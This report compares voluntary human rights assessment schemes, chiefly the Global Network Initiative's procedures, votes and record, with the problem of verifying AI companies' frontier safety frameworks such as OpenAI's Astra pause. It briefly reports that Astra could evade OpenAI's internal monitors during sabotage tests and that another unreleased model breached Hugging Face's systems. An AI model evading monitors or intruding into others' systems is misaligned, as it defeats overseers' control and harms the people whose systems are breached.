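# What voluntary human rights assessment schemes teach about verifying AI companies' safety commitments

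## What is being checked, and what kind of scheme could check it?

In a frontier safety framework, an AI company lists the dangerous capabilities it will test its most advanced models for and states what it will do if it finds one. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, dates its first version to September 2023. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, followed that December. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025).

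The company's central promise is to test the model and hold it back if the safeguards are not good enough. Almost all the evidence about whether it kept that promise is inside the company, in test results, security logs and notes from the meeting where people decided to go ahead. Outsiders see what the company publishes. Homewood and colleagues point out that directors, senior managers and staff on other projects may also have little idea whether the people implementing the framework are following it.

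Clothing brands, timber firms, banks and internet companies have all made voluntary promises about conduct that outsiders could not easily see, and joined schemes meant to make those promises believable. Four of those schemes, the Fair Labor Association, the Forest Stewardship Council, the Equator Principles and the Global Network Initiative, have about a hundred years of operation between them. Their experience is useful here provided that what they check resembles what an AI company promises.

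### What a framework contains

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the early frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that they all provided for tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities and set conditions for halting development if the safeguards fell short. They also allowed each company to revise its framework.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), for example, covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches "Critical" when it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. One way to reach Critical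 in cybersecurity is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human guidance.

A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development. Under the April 2025 text, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI staff compile the test results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators "when available and feasible" if it judges that a release warrants deeper testing. It may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, as long as it admits this publicly, stays more protective than the rival, and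 judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise.

OpenAI had to apply the Critical level for the first time in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model, and was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. Another unreleased OpenAI model had already breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By 18 August, OpenAI had stopped one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, concluded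 that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". OpenAI released the model two days later.

Nobody can tell from OpenAI's posts whether it followed its framework. Some Astra training met the new security requirements and continued through August. If those requirements amount to the Critical standard that the April 2025 version left unspecified, the halt rule permits this. If they do not, all development should have stopped. Or perhaps the rule applies only once OpenAI formally designates a model as Critical, rather than when it "cannot rule out" that level, in which case it did not apply for most of August. OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model got this far, yet on 18 August it was still writing that it would do so. That was an expectation rather than a commitment, and none of this proves a breach.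 OpenAI says it accepted real delays, but outside readers cannot check which runs stopped, for how long, or whether anyone in the Safety Advisory Group objected.

### The Seoul commitments

Only a few companies had safety frameworks before May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed up at the start, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung Electronics, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK government stressed at the time that, in the most extreme case, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

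The full text, preserved in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains qualifications that the headline leaves out. Companies must set their own thresholds for intolerable risk, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments. They must explain how they chose those thresholds and how they will keep risks below them. They must also be transparent with the public about implementation, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Finally, they must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their risks, the adequacy of their framework and their adherence to it.

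Because of those three words, a company that replies "not at all" has kept that commitment. The signatories promised to keep their commitments and to set up internal governance for doing so, but the text creates no body to check that they do.

### Compliance and adequacy

The Seoul text lists adequacy and adherence separately. A compliance review is an outside check of whether a company follows its own framework. An adequacy review is an outside check of whether the framework, if followed, would control the risk. A company could comply fully with a framework that promises very little, or breach a demanding one without endangering anybody, for example by running one test three days late.

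The frameworks are public, so outsiders can do a fair amount to assess their adequacy by reading them. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' documents this way, each against 65 criteria. But reading the frameworks cannot establish whether companies comply with them.

The questions of compliance and adequacy overlap. OpenAI's test for release is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so a reviewer who asks whether the Astra release complied must either judge whether the safeguards are adequate or only confirm that the right committee read the right report and approved it. The second option takes less work but is much less informative. Anyone designing a scheme to check promises containing words like "sufficient" or "appropriate" has to choose a point between these two approaches.

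Safety commitments are also harder to check because they keep changing. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research organisation. Anthropic rewrote the policy comprehensively in February 2026 and had issued four further versions by July, the last being version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). At the end of September, OpenAI was still developing a framework for the safety of training runs, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Revision is sensible when the technology moves this fast, but a reviewer still has to know which version bound the company on the day in question.

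### Who could do the checking

The simplest arrangement is self-assessment. In October 2024 Anthropic published a review of its first year under its policy and listed four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It had replaced the placeholder tasks specified for its tests of model autonomy without updating the policy. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy called for. Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk, and it extended the test interval to six months in its new policy.

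Anthropic was candid to publish that. But the same company wrote the rule, was bound by it, found the breach and judged how much it mattered. Anthropic argued that a longer interval would prevent rushed, low-quality tests, and it may well be right, but outsiders can't tell whether the revision was sensible or just convenient.

In an independent third-party review, a company brings in an outside person or firm, the assessor, to examine it and report. By 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot OpenAI began in November 2026, with outside assessors working on site. Homewood and colleagues expect third-party reviews to increase compliance, partly because research on auditing has found that employees perform better when they anticipate an audit. Their evidence comes from other industries,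 so for AI this remains a forecast. They also see drawbacks, including leaks of sensitive information, staff who censor themselves in front of reviewers, and false reassurance if the reviewer is wrong.

A scheme adds a standing organisation between the company and the assessor. Depending on its rules, the scheme may write the standard, decide who can act as assessor, read the report and issue a determination, its formal verdict on the member. A scheme that companies govern jointly with outside groups, such as NGOs, investors or academics, is a multi-stakeholder initiative. A company that hires its own reviewer can narrow the scope of the review or quietly drop it the next year, and in principle a scheme makes both harder.

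### Four schemes and their origins

Such schemes multiplied in the 1990s and 2000s. MSI Integrity, a nonprofit that grew out of a Harvard Law School project on multi-stakeholder initiatives, traces them to a series of corporate scandals that governments could not or would not deal with by law. Almost 40 international standard-setting initiatives had started by 2010. The situation with AI companies in 2024 was fairly similar, in that the public was alarmed, the industry was global, there was little binding law, and governments were content to announce voluntary commitments.

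The Global Network Initiative began in 2008. Yahoo had given the Chinese government data about the journalist Shi Tao, who went to prison as a result, and Google was censoring its Chinese search engine. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had helped negotiate the scheme, recalled in a letter that trust between internet companies and human rights groups was at "an all-time low" in 2006 (EFF, 2013). At the end of 2016, the scheme had five companies, 11 civil society organisations, 13 academic members and 9 investors, according to MSI Integrity's *Global Network Initiative*. The scheme assesses each company, particularly how it responds when a government wants it to block content or hand over user data.

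The Fair Labor Association was founded in 1999 out of a task force that the Clinton administration convened in 1996, after journalists and campaigners exposed sweatshops making clothes for American brands. Its members include brands, universities and civil society groups. It inspects factory by factory, and each factory usually belongs to a supplier rather than to the brand that made the promise.

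Environmental groups, timber businesses and community organisations founded the Forest Stewardship Council in 1993, after campaigners had boycotted tropical timber and governments at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro had failed to agree a binding treaty on forests. The council's members are divided into environmental, social and economic chambers. The unit assessed is a managed forest, which a certification body (a firm that audits an operation against the standard and issues the certificate) visits and examines.

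Ten banks launched the Equator Principles in June 2003, under pressure from campaigns against lenders that financed destructive dams, pipelines and mines. The unit of assessment is the project that a loan pays for. Only financial institutions can join, so the Equator Principles are not a multi-stakeholder initiative. That makes them a useful comparison, because many proposals for AI amount to an industry club with a published standard.

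AI differs from these cases in two ways. Each of these schemes has a common standard for all its members, whereas every AI company writes its own framework. Also, an auditor can inspect a forest or a factory in person, but a decision to continue a training run leaves only records and memories. AI reviews are therefore most like those of the Global Network Initiative, where the assessor also has to reconstruct decisions that a company made in private.

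### Accountability, capture and the steps of a review

People use "accountability" and "capture" loosely, and neither is much use until it refers to something one could observe.

A scheme produces accountability when it finds breaches, makes them known to someone who can act, and the company then corrects them or faces consequences. A scheme can meet some of these conditions without the others. For example, an assessor may find a locked fire exit and report it to a brand that does nothing. The number of audits or members is not evidence that a scheme meets any of the three conditions.

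When a scheme finds no violations, its members may be behaving well, or its checks may be unable to detect violations. Telling which is true requires evidence from outside the scheme, such as court files, leaks, satellite images of forests, or interviews with workers away from the factory.

Capture means that the assessed companies have gained enough control over the standards, the assessors, the evidence or the verdicts to weaken the check. Influence alone is not capture, since companies know their own operations and a standard written without them may be unworkable. Examples of capture would be a requirement that is dropped after members miss it, an assessor who loses clients after writing harsh reports, a list of inspection sites that the company drew up to avoid the bad ones, or an adverse verdict that company delegates voted down. By that measure, Anthropic's longer test interval is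 a reason to look closer but does not establish capture. A check can also be weak without being captured, because an assessor with two days and a small budget will miss things even when the company wants them found.

A review must complete six steps no matter who runs it, and later steps cannot make up for a failure at an earlier one.

1. Standard. There has to be a text definite enough to breach. "Halt further development" comes close. "Sufficiently minimize" does not, until someone spells out what would be sufficient.
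2. Access. The assessor sees the relevant documents, systems and people. For Astra that would mean the capability and safeguards reports, the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning, and the records of which training runs stopped and when.
3. Examination. The assessor tests that material against the standard, with enough time and skill to do it and some freedom to choose what to sample. Reading a memo that orders a pause is one thing, and checking that the computers went idle is another.
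4. Verdict. Someone declares that the company complied or did not. This may be the assessor, or a scheme's board working from the assessor's report.
5. Disclosure. The verdict reaches people who can use it, whether directors, regulators, customers or the public. Companies do sometimes volunteer bad news: OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's release, includes the finding that the model could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage tasks. OpenAI still chose what went into that document.
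6. Correction. The company repairs the fault by a set date and somebody confirms the repair, or it pays a price. In a factory this might mean unlocking a door. For a frontier model it could mean stopping a training run, or withdrawing a product that millions of people already use, and the pauses of August 2026 happened because OpenAI itself decided on them.

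## How does the Global Network Initiative assess a company?

A hypothetical messaging company joins the Global Network Initiative in early 2023. A few months later, police in a country where it operates demand a journalist's contact list. The company decides privately how to respond, and the journalist may never find out. A year or more later, the Initiative has to determine whether the company handles such demands as it promised.

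Members sign up to the Principles on Freedom of Expression and Privacy, which do not oblige them to refuse government demands. The Global Network Initiative's *Assessment FAQ* explains that members should obey the law wherever they operate, and should "avoid, minimize, or otherwise address" the harm when that law falls short of international human rights standards. Under the Implementation Guidelines, a company that receives a government demand should ask for it in writing, with its legal basis, interpret it narrowly, keep a record and, in appropriate circumstances, challenge it in court. A company that does all this and then complies with the demand may well have kept its promise.

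The standard for the verdict is even looser. Reviewers look for a "good faith effort" to put the principles into practice, "with improvement over time". They judge the company's whole record over the period, so it can mishandle the journalist's case and still get a favourable verdict. The Initiative argues that large companies receive thousands of government requests a year, and nobody could determine whether they dealt with every one properly. That is a good reason not to certify every decision, but it doesn't explain why reviewers give no formal verdict on the handful they examine in detail.

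### Choosing the assessor

The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024) sets out the procedure for the fifth round of assessments, which began in July 2024. After a year of membership, a company answers a long questionnaire about its policies and presents the answers to the Initiative's board. Board members can name problems they want the company to address in its first independent assessment, but nobody issues a verdict at this stage. Independent assessments then follow every two to three years.

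For these, the company must use an organisation that the Initiative has approved as an assessor. An applicant submits the CVs of the people who would do the work, agrees to criteria on independence and competence, attends training and signs a contract with the Initiative. It must renew its approval every two years. In 2024 the Initiative approved six new assessors and renewed seven, according to its *GNI Annual Report 2024*. The toolkit gives the power to approve assessors to the Accountability Committee, which any member can apply to join, but the FAQ still assigns it to the board.

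The company chooses an assessor from the pool and pays it. Their contract covers the price, timetable, confidentiality and geographical scope. A company that doesn't want to discuss its business in a particular country is therefore negotiating the scope with a firm it pays. However, the assessor must describe in its report which regions and business lines it covered, so reviewers have a chance to notice a gap.

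Several rules protect the assessor's independence. Any member of the Global Network Initiative can object to the company's choice of assessor, and the board settles the objection by a simple majority. According to the Initiative's FAQ, the assessor must follow a gifts policy, charge no more than customary fees and disclose its ties to the company. For 12 months after the assessment, it may not seek a job at the company or do any advisory or assessment work for it that relates to the Initiative. But this ban ends before the next assessment, which is two or three years later, so it does not stop the same firm from doing that one too. An assessor who wants the repeat business therefore has a reason to be lenient, though it would take evidence to show whether assessors act on it.

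### The questionnaire and the eight cases

One half of an assessment is the process review, in which the assessor examines whether the company has suitable systems: who is in charge of human rights, how the company spots risks in new products and countries, what staff must do when a government makes a demand, and what the company tells its users. The Global Network Initiative suggests a 50-word answer on how the company's board oversees all this and a 500-word answer on the policies for handling government demands. A company on its second or later assessment can reuse old answers word for word if nothing important has changed and the assessor notes this.

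The company may write the first draft of the report, except for the parts on scope and access to information, the list of concerns and recommendations, and the comments at the end of each case study, which only the assessor can write. For everything else, the assessor can work from the company's draft, asking further questions and requesting proof, but remains responsible for the content. This makes assessments cheaper, and the company knows its own systems best. However, it also lets the company choose how to present events, and someone checking a draft will notice a false statement more easily than an omission.

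The second half consists of case studies, typically eight, meant to show whether the systems work in practice. The Initiative suggests that four should concern specific government requests (two about expression and two about privacy) and that at least two more should show how the company's own risk research affected a decision. The others might deal with lobbying or with the company's grievance mechanism, through which users can complain and get an answer. The set should include refusals and court challenges as well as cases where the company complied. Whoever drafts a case has to use original documents and interview the people who handled it.

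Assessors used to look at more cases per company. In the 2015/16 round they examined 59 cases across five companies, an average of almost 12 each, according to a Global Network Initiative announcement (2016).

The Global Network Initiative gives its NGO, academic and investor members a part in selecting the eight cases, because companies choosing alone could pick flattering ones. A working group of these members draws up a list of suggested cases for each company and states which principle each case raises. A press freedom group that had heard about the journalist's contact list, for example, could have that case added to the suggestions for the messaging company. The working group also holds a call with the company and the assessor. The company then nominates its own cases, the assessor considers both lists and suggests a set, and the company and assessor agree on the final eight.

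The company can therefore keep a case out, but if the outside members recommended that case, the assessor must name it in the report and explain why it was left out. Some of the people who suggested the case may read that explanation before voting on the company. This is one of the better ideas in the procedure, because it takes almost no extra work and makes a company that rejects an awkward case justify itself to people who know why the case is awkward.

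Outsiders can suggest only cases they have heard of, so a case about a secret demand has to come from the company's own list or from the assessor's expertise. The Initiative also discourages everyone from choosing cases where the company can't reveal enough for a proper discussion. That is understandable, since reviewers would learn nothing from a page of redactions, but it probably excludes many national security orders, where users have the least protection from anyone else.

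Eight hand-picked cases also cannot show how often a company gets things wrong. An assessor would need to draw requests at random from the company's files to find that out. This should be feasible, because the Implementation Guidelines already call for detailed records of every government request, but the Initiative does not ask for random sampling.

Since 2024, a company may also bring a live case to the Accountability Committee before its assessment, to get advice while it can still use it. The Initiative calls this a tabletop exercise. If the company later counts the exercise as one of its eight cases, the assessor checks that the information it gave the committee was accurate and complete. Some committee members could then be judging how a company handled a problem they had advised it on.

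### What the company can withhold

The people who vote see a report rather than the company's files, and the company has several chances to limit what the report contains.

The Global Network Initiative allows a company to withhold information from the assessor on grounds of a legal ban on disclosure, lawyer-client privilege, users' privacy, contracts with third parties, or competition. The company must tell the assessor what kinds of information it is withholding, as specifically as practicable. The assessor must state in the report whether it had enough access, and must comment on any instance where missing information materially affected the work. Without these statements, reviewers would struggle to tell a thorough report from a thin one. The Initiative sets no automatic penalty when an assessor reports insufficient access, so the reviewers must decide how much it matters.

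The assessor may include non-public information in the report only with the company's express permission. The company reads the draft, corrects errors, suggests revisions and marks what it wants removed for confidentiality. It can do much the same with the assessor's final draft. A law firm working for the Initiative free of charge then checks the report for antitrust problems, because the reviewers include competing companies and competition law limits what rivals may tell each other. Any scheme that put staff from one AI developer on a panel judging another would need a similar check.

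Reviewers get access to the finished report three weeks before they meet. They read it through a secure portal and may not download or print it. At the meeting they can question the assessor, but they may not try to extract confidential information that is not in the report, and the assessor may not volunteer any. If confidentiality prevents a full answer, the assessor has to say so.

The Global Network Initiative has always argued that it needs this secrecy. In 2016 it described the process as "confidential by design", because confidentiality lets companies discuss sensitive government requests with NGOs, investors and other companies. This is a good argument, since a company with employees in an authoritarian country won't describe its dealings with the security services there if a leak could put those employees at risk.

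But the voters then depend on a text that the company has edited twice. Suppose the messaging company concludes that it can't name the country in the journalist's case. The rules allow this if the company finds another way to make discussion possible. An NGO reviewer who has worked in that country for years would know whether the police had followed their own procedures, but can't use that knowledge without being told which country it is.

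### The vote

Under the rules of the Global Network Initiative, the assessor gathers the evidence and a task force of the Accountability Committee first decides the outcome. The company makes an opening statement, the assessor presents the findings, and the reviewers ask questions. They must spend at least an hour on each company. The assessor then leaves, and the task force discusses its determination, on which the company under assessment has no vote.

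If the members do not reach a consensus, a determination needs a two-thirds majority of the task force and the support of at least half the members in each constituency. The Initiative's voting form shows a task force of twelve:

| Constituency | Members | Fewest "yes" votes for a favourable verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 6 | 3 |
| NGOs | 3 | 2 |
| Academics | 2 | 1 |
| Investors | 1 | 1 |
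| Whole task force | 12 | 8 |

Companies hold half the votes but cannot clear a fellow member by themselves. Any two of the three NGO members can block a favourable verdict, and so can the lone investor. In principle, this strongly protects against companies going easy on each other.

The requirements for failing a company are less clear. The form has one box for a company that is making a good faith effort and one for a company that is not, and it lists both results as supermajority decisions. It doesn't cover what happens if seven members vote yes and five vote no. If an unfavourable verdict does need eight votes and half of every constituency, at least three companies have to agree that another company failed, so the rule that stops companies from clearing each other would also let them block an unfavourable verdict.

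The task force's determination is provisional, and the board makes the final decision. The Global Network Initiative's *Governance Charter* provides for up to six directors from companies, three from NGOs, two from academia and one from investors, plus an independent chair. The board receives the assessor's report, a summary of the discussion, the votes and any signed statements from task force members, including dissents. If the board accepts a favourable determination unchanged, the process ends. Before departing from a favourable determination, the board must meet the task force and the company. If the task force finds against a company or thinks that it needs corrective action, the company and its assessor can attend the board meeting and join the discussion.

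### When a company falls short

Most assessments end with recommendations, which the company can modify or reject as long as it explains its decision to the task force. At the next assessment, two or three years later, the assessor reports on what the company did about each recommendation, and the reviewers must treat the company's engagement with the recommendations as an important factor.

A more serious finding leads to a corrective action plan, which lists the steps the company must take, with a timeline and measures of success. The Global Network Initiative's *Accountability, Policy & Learning Framework* requires this plan whenever the assessor's final report identifies a particular compliance problem or a pattern of them. The company writes the plan, carries it out and reports its progress to the Initiative's executive director at set intervals. The rules do not require an outsider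 to check that the problem has been fixed before the next assessment.

The board can also place a company under special review if the company is not in compliance, no longer meets the conditions of membership, or has failed to fix problems found in an earlier assessment. The review lasts 120 days, but the board can end it early if the company fixes the problems, or extend it for as long as the company needs. A company that still fails to meet the requirements can lose its membership after notice and a chance to fix the problem. It may reapply after two years.

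The Global Network Initiative requires a supermajority vote of its board to impose a special review, and another to expel a member. If every seat is filled and no director has to stand aside, a supermajority is nine of the thirteen directors, including at least three from companies. Four company directors voting together can therefore block a special review, even if everyone else on the board wants one.

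Expulsion would embarrass a company, but the Initiative would lose the company's membership fees and its access to the company's records. Companies, foundations, governments and other donors fund the Initiative. It can't fine anyone or order a company to compensate the journalist. It plans to create a complaints procedure for the public. Until then, the charter provides for it to forward complaints to the company concerned.

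### What the public learns

The assessor's report stays confidential. The Global Network Initiative publishes the board's determination on each company in a section of its annual report, along with a summary of progress, general lessons and examples of the kinds of government requests that came up. It mostly presents the cases in aggregate and without names. The assessed companies and the board agree on what to publish, and each company has the right to exclude any non-public information it shared.

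Each company must also publish its own account of the outcome, normally within six months of the annual report. The company chooses the format, though the Initiative suggests a thorough blog post or a section of a sustainability report. The Initiative also suggests topics, such as a policy that changed or the assessor's recommendations, but none is compulsory.

*Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (Anjum, 2026) describes recommendations to three companies that had just had their first assessments. Zoom should set up a dedicated human rights function under a senior director. The African telecoms group MTN should simplify its human rights manual for local staff who are not experts. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, should write down standard procedures for responding to government demands. These recommendations are specific enough for an outsider to ask in 2028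 whether the companies acted on them, but they don't show how any of the three treated a particular user.

The results also arrive late. For a company first assessed in the second half of 2024, like the imaginary messaging company, the review period ended on 30 June 2024, and the board was due to reach its verdict in the first half of 2025. The Initiative published the annual report covering the 2025 verdicts on 4 November 2026 (Anjum, 2026, *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report*). It also covered Google and Meta, whose review periods reached back to 2022. A delay of two years or more may be tolerable for a company's policy on police requests, which changes slowly, but OpenAI released Astra about four weeks after pausing work on it.

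The Initiative has also become more careful about the words it uses for a good result. In July 2016 it announced that its board had found Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft and Yahoo "compliant with the GNI Principles". The next paragraph explained that this meant the companies were making good faith efforts and improving. Google's *Global Network Initiative releases 2015 Assessment Report* (2016) reported that the board had found the company "compliant", without mentioning good faith in the same sentence. A reader could easily have thought that someone had checked Google's conduct against a list of rules and found no breaches.

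Under the current rules, a company that announces its result before the round is over must use the "good faith effort" wording and avoid terms like "compliance" or "pass". The standard has not become stricter or weaker since 2016, but the new wording is more accurate because the reviewers never certified that a company had kept every promise. It also prevents members from advertising the Initiative's verdict as proof that they did. The older language remains in some of the Initiative's own documents. Its charter still lists "determination of compliance" among the decisions that need a supermajority, and the toolkit describes public reporting as a way to inform people about companies' compliance.

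### What changed in 2024

Before the fifth round, only the board reviewed assessments, and it reviewed all companies at about the same time. This was manageable in 2013/14, when there were three companies, but by the fourth round there were 11 (Aung 2025, *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment*). The Initiative had also grown from 22 members to more than 100, and most of them had no part in the process meant to hold companies to account.

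So the Initiative created the task forces, which draw on the wider membership, and spread the assessments over several periods. An expert on Pakistani telecoms law, for example, can now question a company directly without being on the board. More people also see each report, which may be one reason the rules on portals and printing are so detailed. The assessments have fallen behind the new timetable. Aung, who manages them, expected the last to take place in the second half of 2025, but only six of the 15 companies due for assessment had finished by the end of that year. Microsoft, Nokia, Ericsson and Cloudflare were among those that followed in 2026, and the Initiative will report on them in 2027.

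A second reform lets assessors rely on checks that the law already requires. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms must assess the risks their services create and undergo independent audits. Aung (2024) explains in *Adapting GNI's Assessment Process to Meet Evolving Expectations* that an assessor may be able to use the audit report to verify a platform's human rights due diligence, meaning its efforts to find and reduce the harm it might cause. Work done for the Initiative can also help a company comply with the Act. According to Anjum, Google built the Act's requirements into risk processes that the Initiative's principles had already influenced. Wikimedia based both its 2025 assessment and its first risk assessment under the Act on impact assessments from 2020 and 2024.

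Aung maintains that relying on the Act's audits saves effort without lowering the quality of the assurance. It makes little sense for two sets of auditors to ask the same staff the same questions. But an audit under the Act tests whether a company meets its obligations in Europe, while the Initiative cares a great deal about what happens when police in an authoritarian country ask for data. The substitution is sound only where the two sets of requirements match. The Initiative has written guidance on when they do, but keeps it confidential, partly to protect companies' employees in restrictive countries, so outsiders can't tell how much of an assessment now relies on the Act's audits.

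The Initiative also adapted the questions to different kinds of business. Ericsson and Nokia sell network equipment and do not usually receive demands for user data, so they can present cases about how they vet government customers before a sale. Assessors now pay more attention to indirect pressure. Aung gives the example of vague laws against "harmful" content, which lead companies to remove posts even when no official asks them to.

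The last reform is that assessors now look, mainly through the case studies, at how companies examine the risks of AI features, including generative AI. According to Anjum, for example, Zoom reported in its 2025 assessment that it carries out privacy impact assessments for such features. Google, Meta and Microsoft all belong to the Initiative and have all signed the Seoul commitments, so assessors with a duty of confidentiality already examine three companies that develop frontier models. However, they assess freedom of expression and privacy, and they have no mandate under the Initiative's principles to check whether a company tested a model for dangerous capabilities or held it back when it should have.

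## What have the Global Network Initiative's assessments found, and what have they missed?

The Global Network Initiative has never publicly failed a company. In its first four rounds of assessments, its 30 verdicts on 14 companies were all favourable. It has reported no failures from the unfinished fifth round.

| Round | Results published | Companies | Reported failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | April 2012 (policies) and January 2014 (cases) | 3 | 0 |
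| Second | July 2016 | 5 | 0 |
| Third | April 2020 | 11 | 0 |
| Fourth | October 2023 | 11 | 0 |
| Fifth, unfinished | In part | 6 by the end of 2025 | 0 |

The Initiative has to publish every determination, so any failure should be public. But a company can leave before it is assessed, so the perfect record covers only companies that stayed long enough to get a determination. Three smaller members, Evoca, Websense and Procera Networks, had joined by January 2014, when Human Rights Watch (2014) expected them to go through assessments "in the next several years". None of them was assessed in the next three rounds. Millicom and Telefónica passed in the third round and were absent from the fourth. There may be ordinary reasons for these absences, such as a takeover or a small firm's budget.

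### Two dates for the first round

The Initiative did its first assessments in two parts, so some sources date them to 2011–12 and others to 2013–14. In 2011 and early 2012, assessors from the law firm Foley Hoag and the accounting firms KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers examined whether Google, Microsoft and Yahoo had suitable policies. The Global Network Initiative's *2011 Annual Report* (2012) stressed that these reviews "were not audits" and produced no formal opinion. The board discussed the reviews in February 2012, using redacted copies of the reports.

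The second half, on how the companies had handled actual cases, was due to finish in the first half of 2013. The Global Network Initiative published the results, together with its first real verdicts, on 8 January 2014 in *GNI Report Finds Google, Microsoft, and Yahoo Compliant with Free Expression* (2014). The Initiative counts the two halves as one assessment, so *The GNI Principles at Work* (2023), its public report on the fourth round, lists Google, Microsoft and Yahoo as having completed four each. It merged the policy review and the case review after the first round, so later rounds have a single date.

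### What the companies changed

The assessments mostly produce non-binding advice. In 2012 assessors recommended that companies consult human rights groups when assessing risks and check suppliers whose contracts predated the Initiative. The 2014 recommendations included considering human rights before buying another company and limiting access to user data to employees who need it, according to Hickok, writing for the Centre for Internet and Society, a Bangalore-based member of the Initiative.

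The board can add its own recommendations, according to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Tech & telecom companies make progress implementing the GNI Principles*. In the 2018/19 round, it made five in total, to four of the 11 companies. The other seven received a favourable verdict and no formal recommendations from the board.

Some companies did change their practices. Facebook used to publish only statistics on government requests. Perault, who was a policy director at Facebook, writes in *Facebook's Experiences with the GNI Independent Assessment* that the company's first assessment helped persuade it to describe individual cases too, and it published four in April 2016. This is a company praising its own progress, but anyone could check that the four cases appeared. Facebook also credited its work with the Initiative for better notices to users when it blocks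 content on a government's orders.

A more striking example comes from Russia, where the authorities had been using software piracy law against NGOs and the media. Microsoft worked with Human Rights First, an NGO that also belonged to the Initiative, and gave such groups a free licence for the software they were already using. The Global Network Initiative reported that this led to dropped charges and the return of seized computers. But the work began in 2010, before the first assessment, so it is evidence for regular contact between companies and NGOs rather than for the assessments.

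The 2014 assessors also reviewed a case in which a government asked a company to block search results for a news story in one country. The company asked for a legal basis, got no reply, and left the results up. Human Rights Watch thought such cases showed companies resisting censorship more systematically than before. They may well have been, but other factors could also explain the change. Google had been publishing figures on government requests since 2010, and Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about mass surveillance gave every internet company a strong reason to stand up to governments. Isolating the effect of the assessments would require comparing members with similar companies outside the Initiative, which none of these accounts does.

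### What the first assessors did not see

In the first round, assessors concentrated on the products that "in the company's view" carried the greatest risks. A post on a privacy lawyer's blog, *Global Networking Initiative assesses Google, Microsoft, and Yahoo on compliance* (2014), welcomed the results but raised concerns that Microsoft's assessment had excluded Skype's service in China. The exclusion was odd, since the Initiative exists largely because of internet companies' conduct in China.

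The companies also withheld documents, and the Global Network Initiative's *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014) acknowledged that claims of lawyer-client privilege had limited what the assessors could see. In *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments*, the digital rights group Access Now objected that the companies had proposed the cases themselves, that the published recommendations didn't name the company each was for, and that companies faced no clear penalties for ignoring them.

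The Initiative has dealt with some of this. In the fourth round, 68 of the 88 cases responded to suggestions from NGOs, academics and investors. The public report gave examples of the recommendations made to each company where the Initiative thought it could. Companies had to tell the board within a year what they had done about their recommendations, but the penalties for ignoring one are still vague.

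### Yahoo's email scanning

On 7 July 2016 the Initiative announced that Yahoo and four other companies complied with its principles. On 4 October, Reuters' *Yahoo Has Reportedly Been Spying on Hundreds of Millions of Its Mail* (2016) reported that in 2015 the company had secretly built software to search all its customers' incoming email for a set of characters supplied by US intelligence officials. The sources were two former employees and a third person who knew about the events.

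According to these sources, Yahoo's lawyers had received a classified order. Chief executive Marissa Mayer and other executives decided to obey, partly because they expected to lose in court. Mayer and the company's top lawyer had email engineers write the program without telling Yahoo's security team. The team discovered it in May 2015, within weeks of its installation, and at first thought hackers had broken in. Alex Stamos, the head of security, resigned and told staff that a programming flaw could have let hackers read the stored emails.

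Yahoo first responded that it was a law-abiding company. It then called the story "misleading" but would not explain why, according to Reuters' *Yahoo Email Scan Report Raises Human Rights Concerns* (2016).

The July verdict probably covered the period of the scanning, though the Initiative's announcement gives no dates for Yahoo. Facebook's assessment in the same round covered October 2013 to September 2015. If Yahoo's covered the same two years, the program was running well within that period. The first round covered 2011 to 2013, and the third began with events from 1 July 2016, according to Media Rights Agenda's *GNI Publishes Assessment Report of Member Companies*. So if the second round did not cover the installation of the program, no round did.

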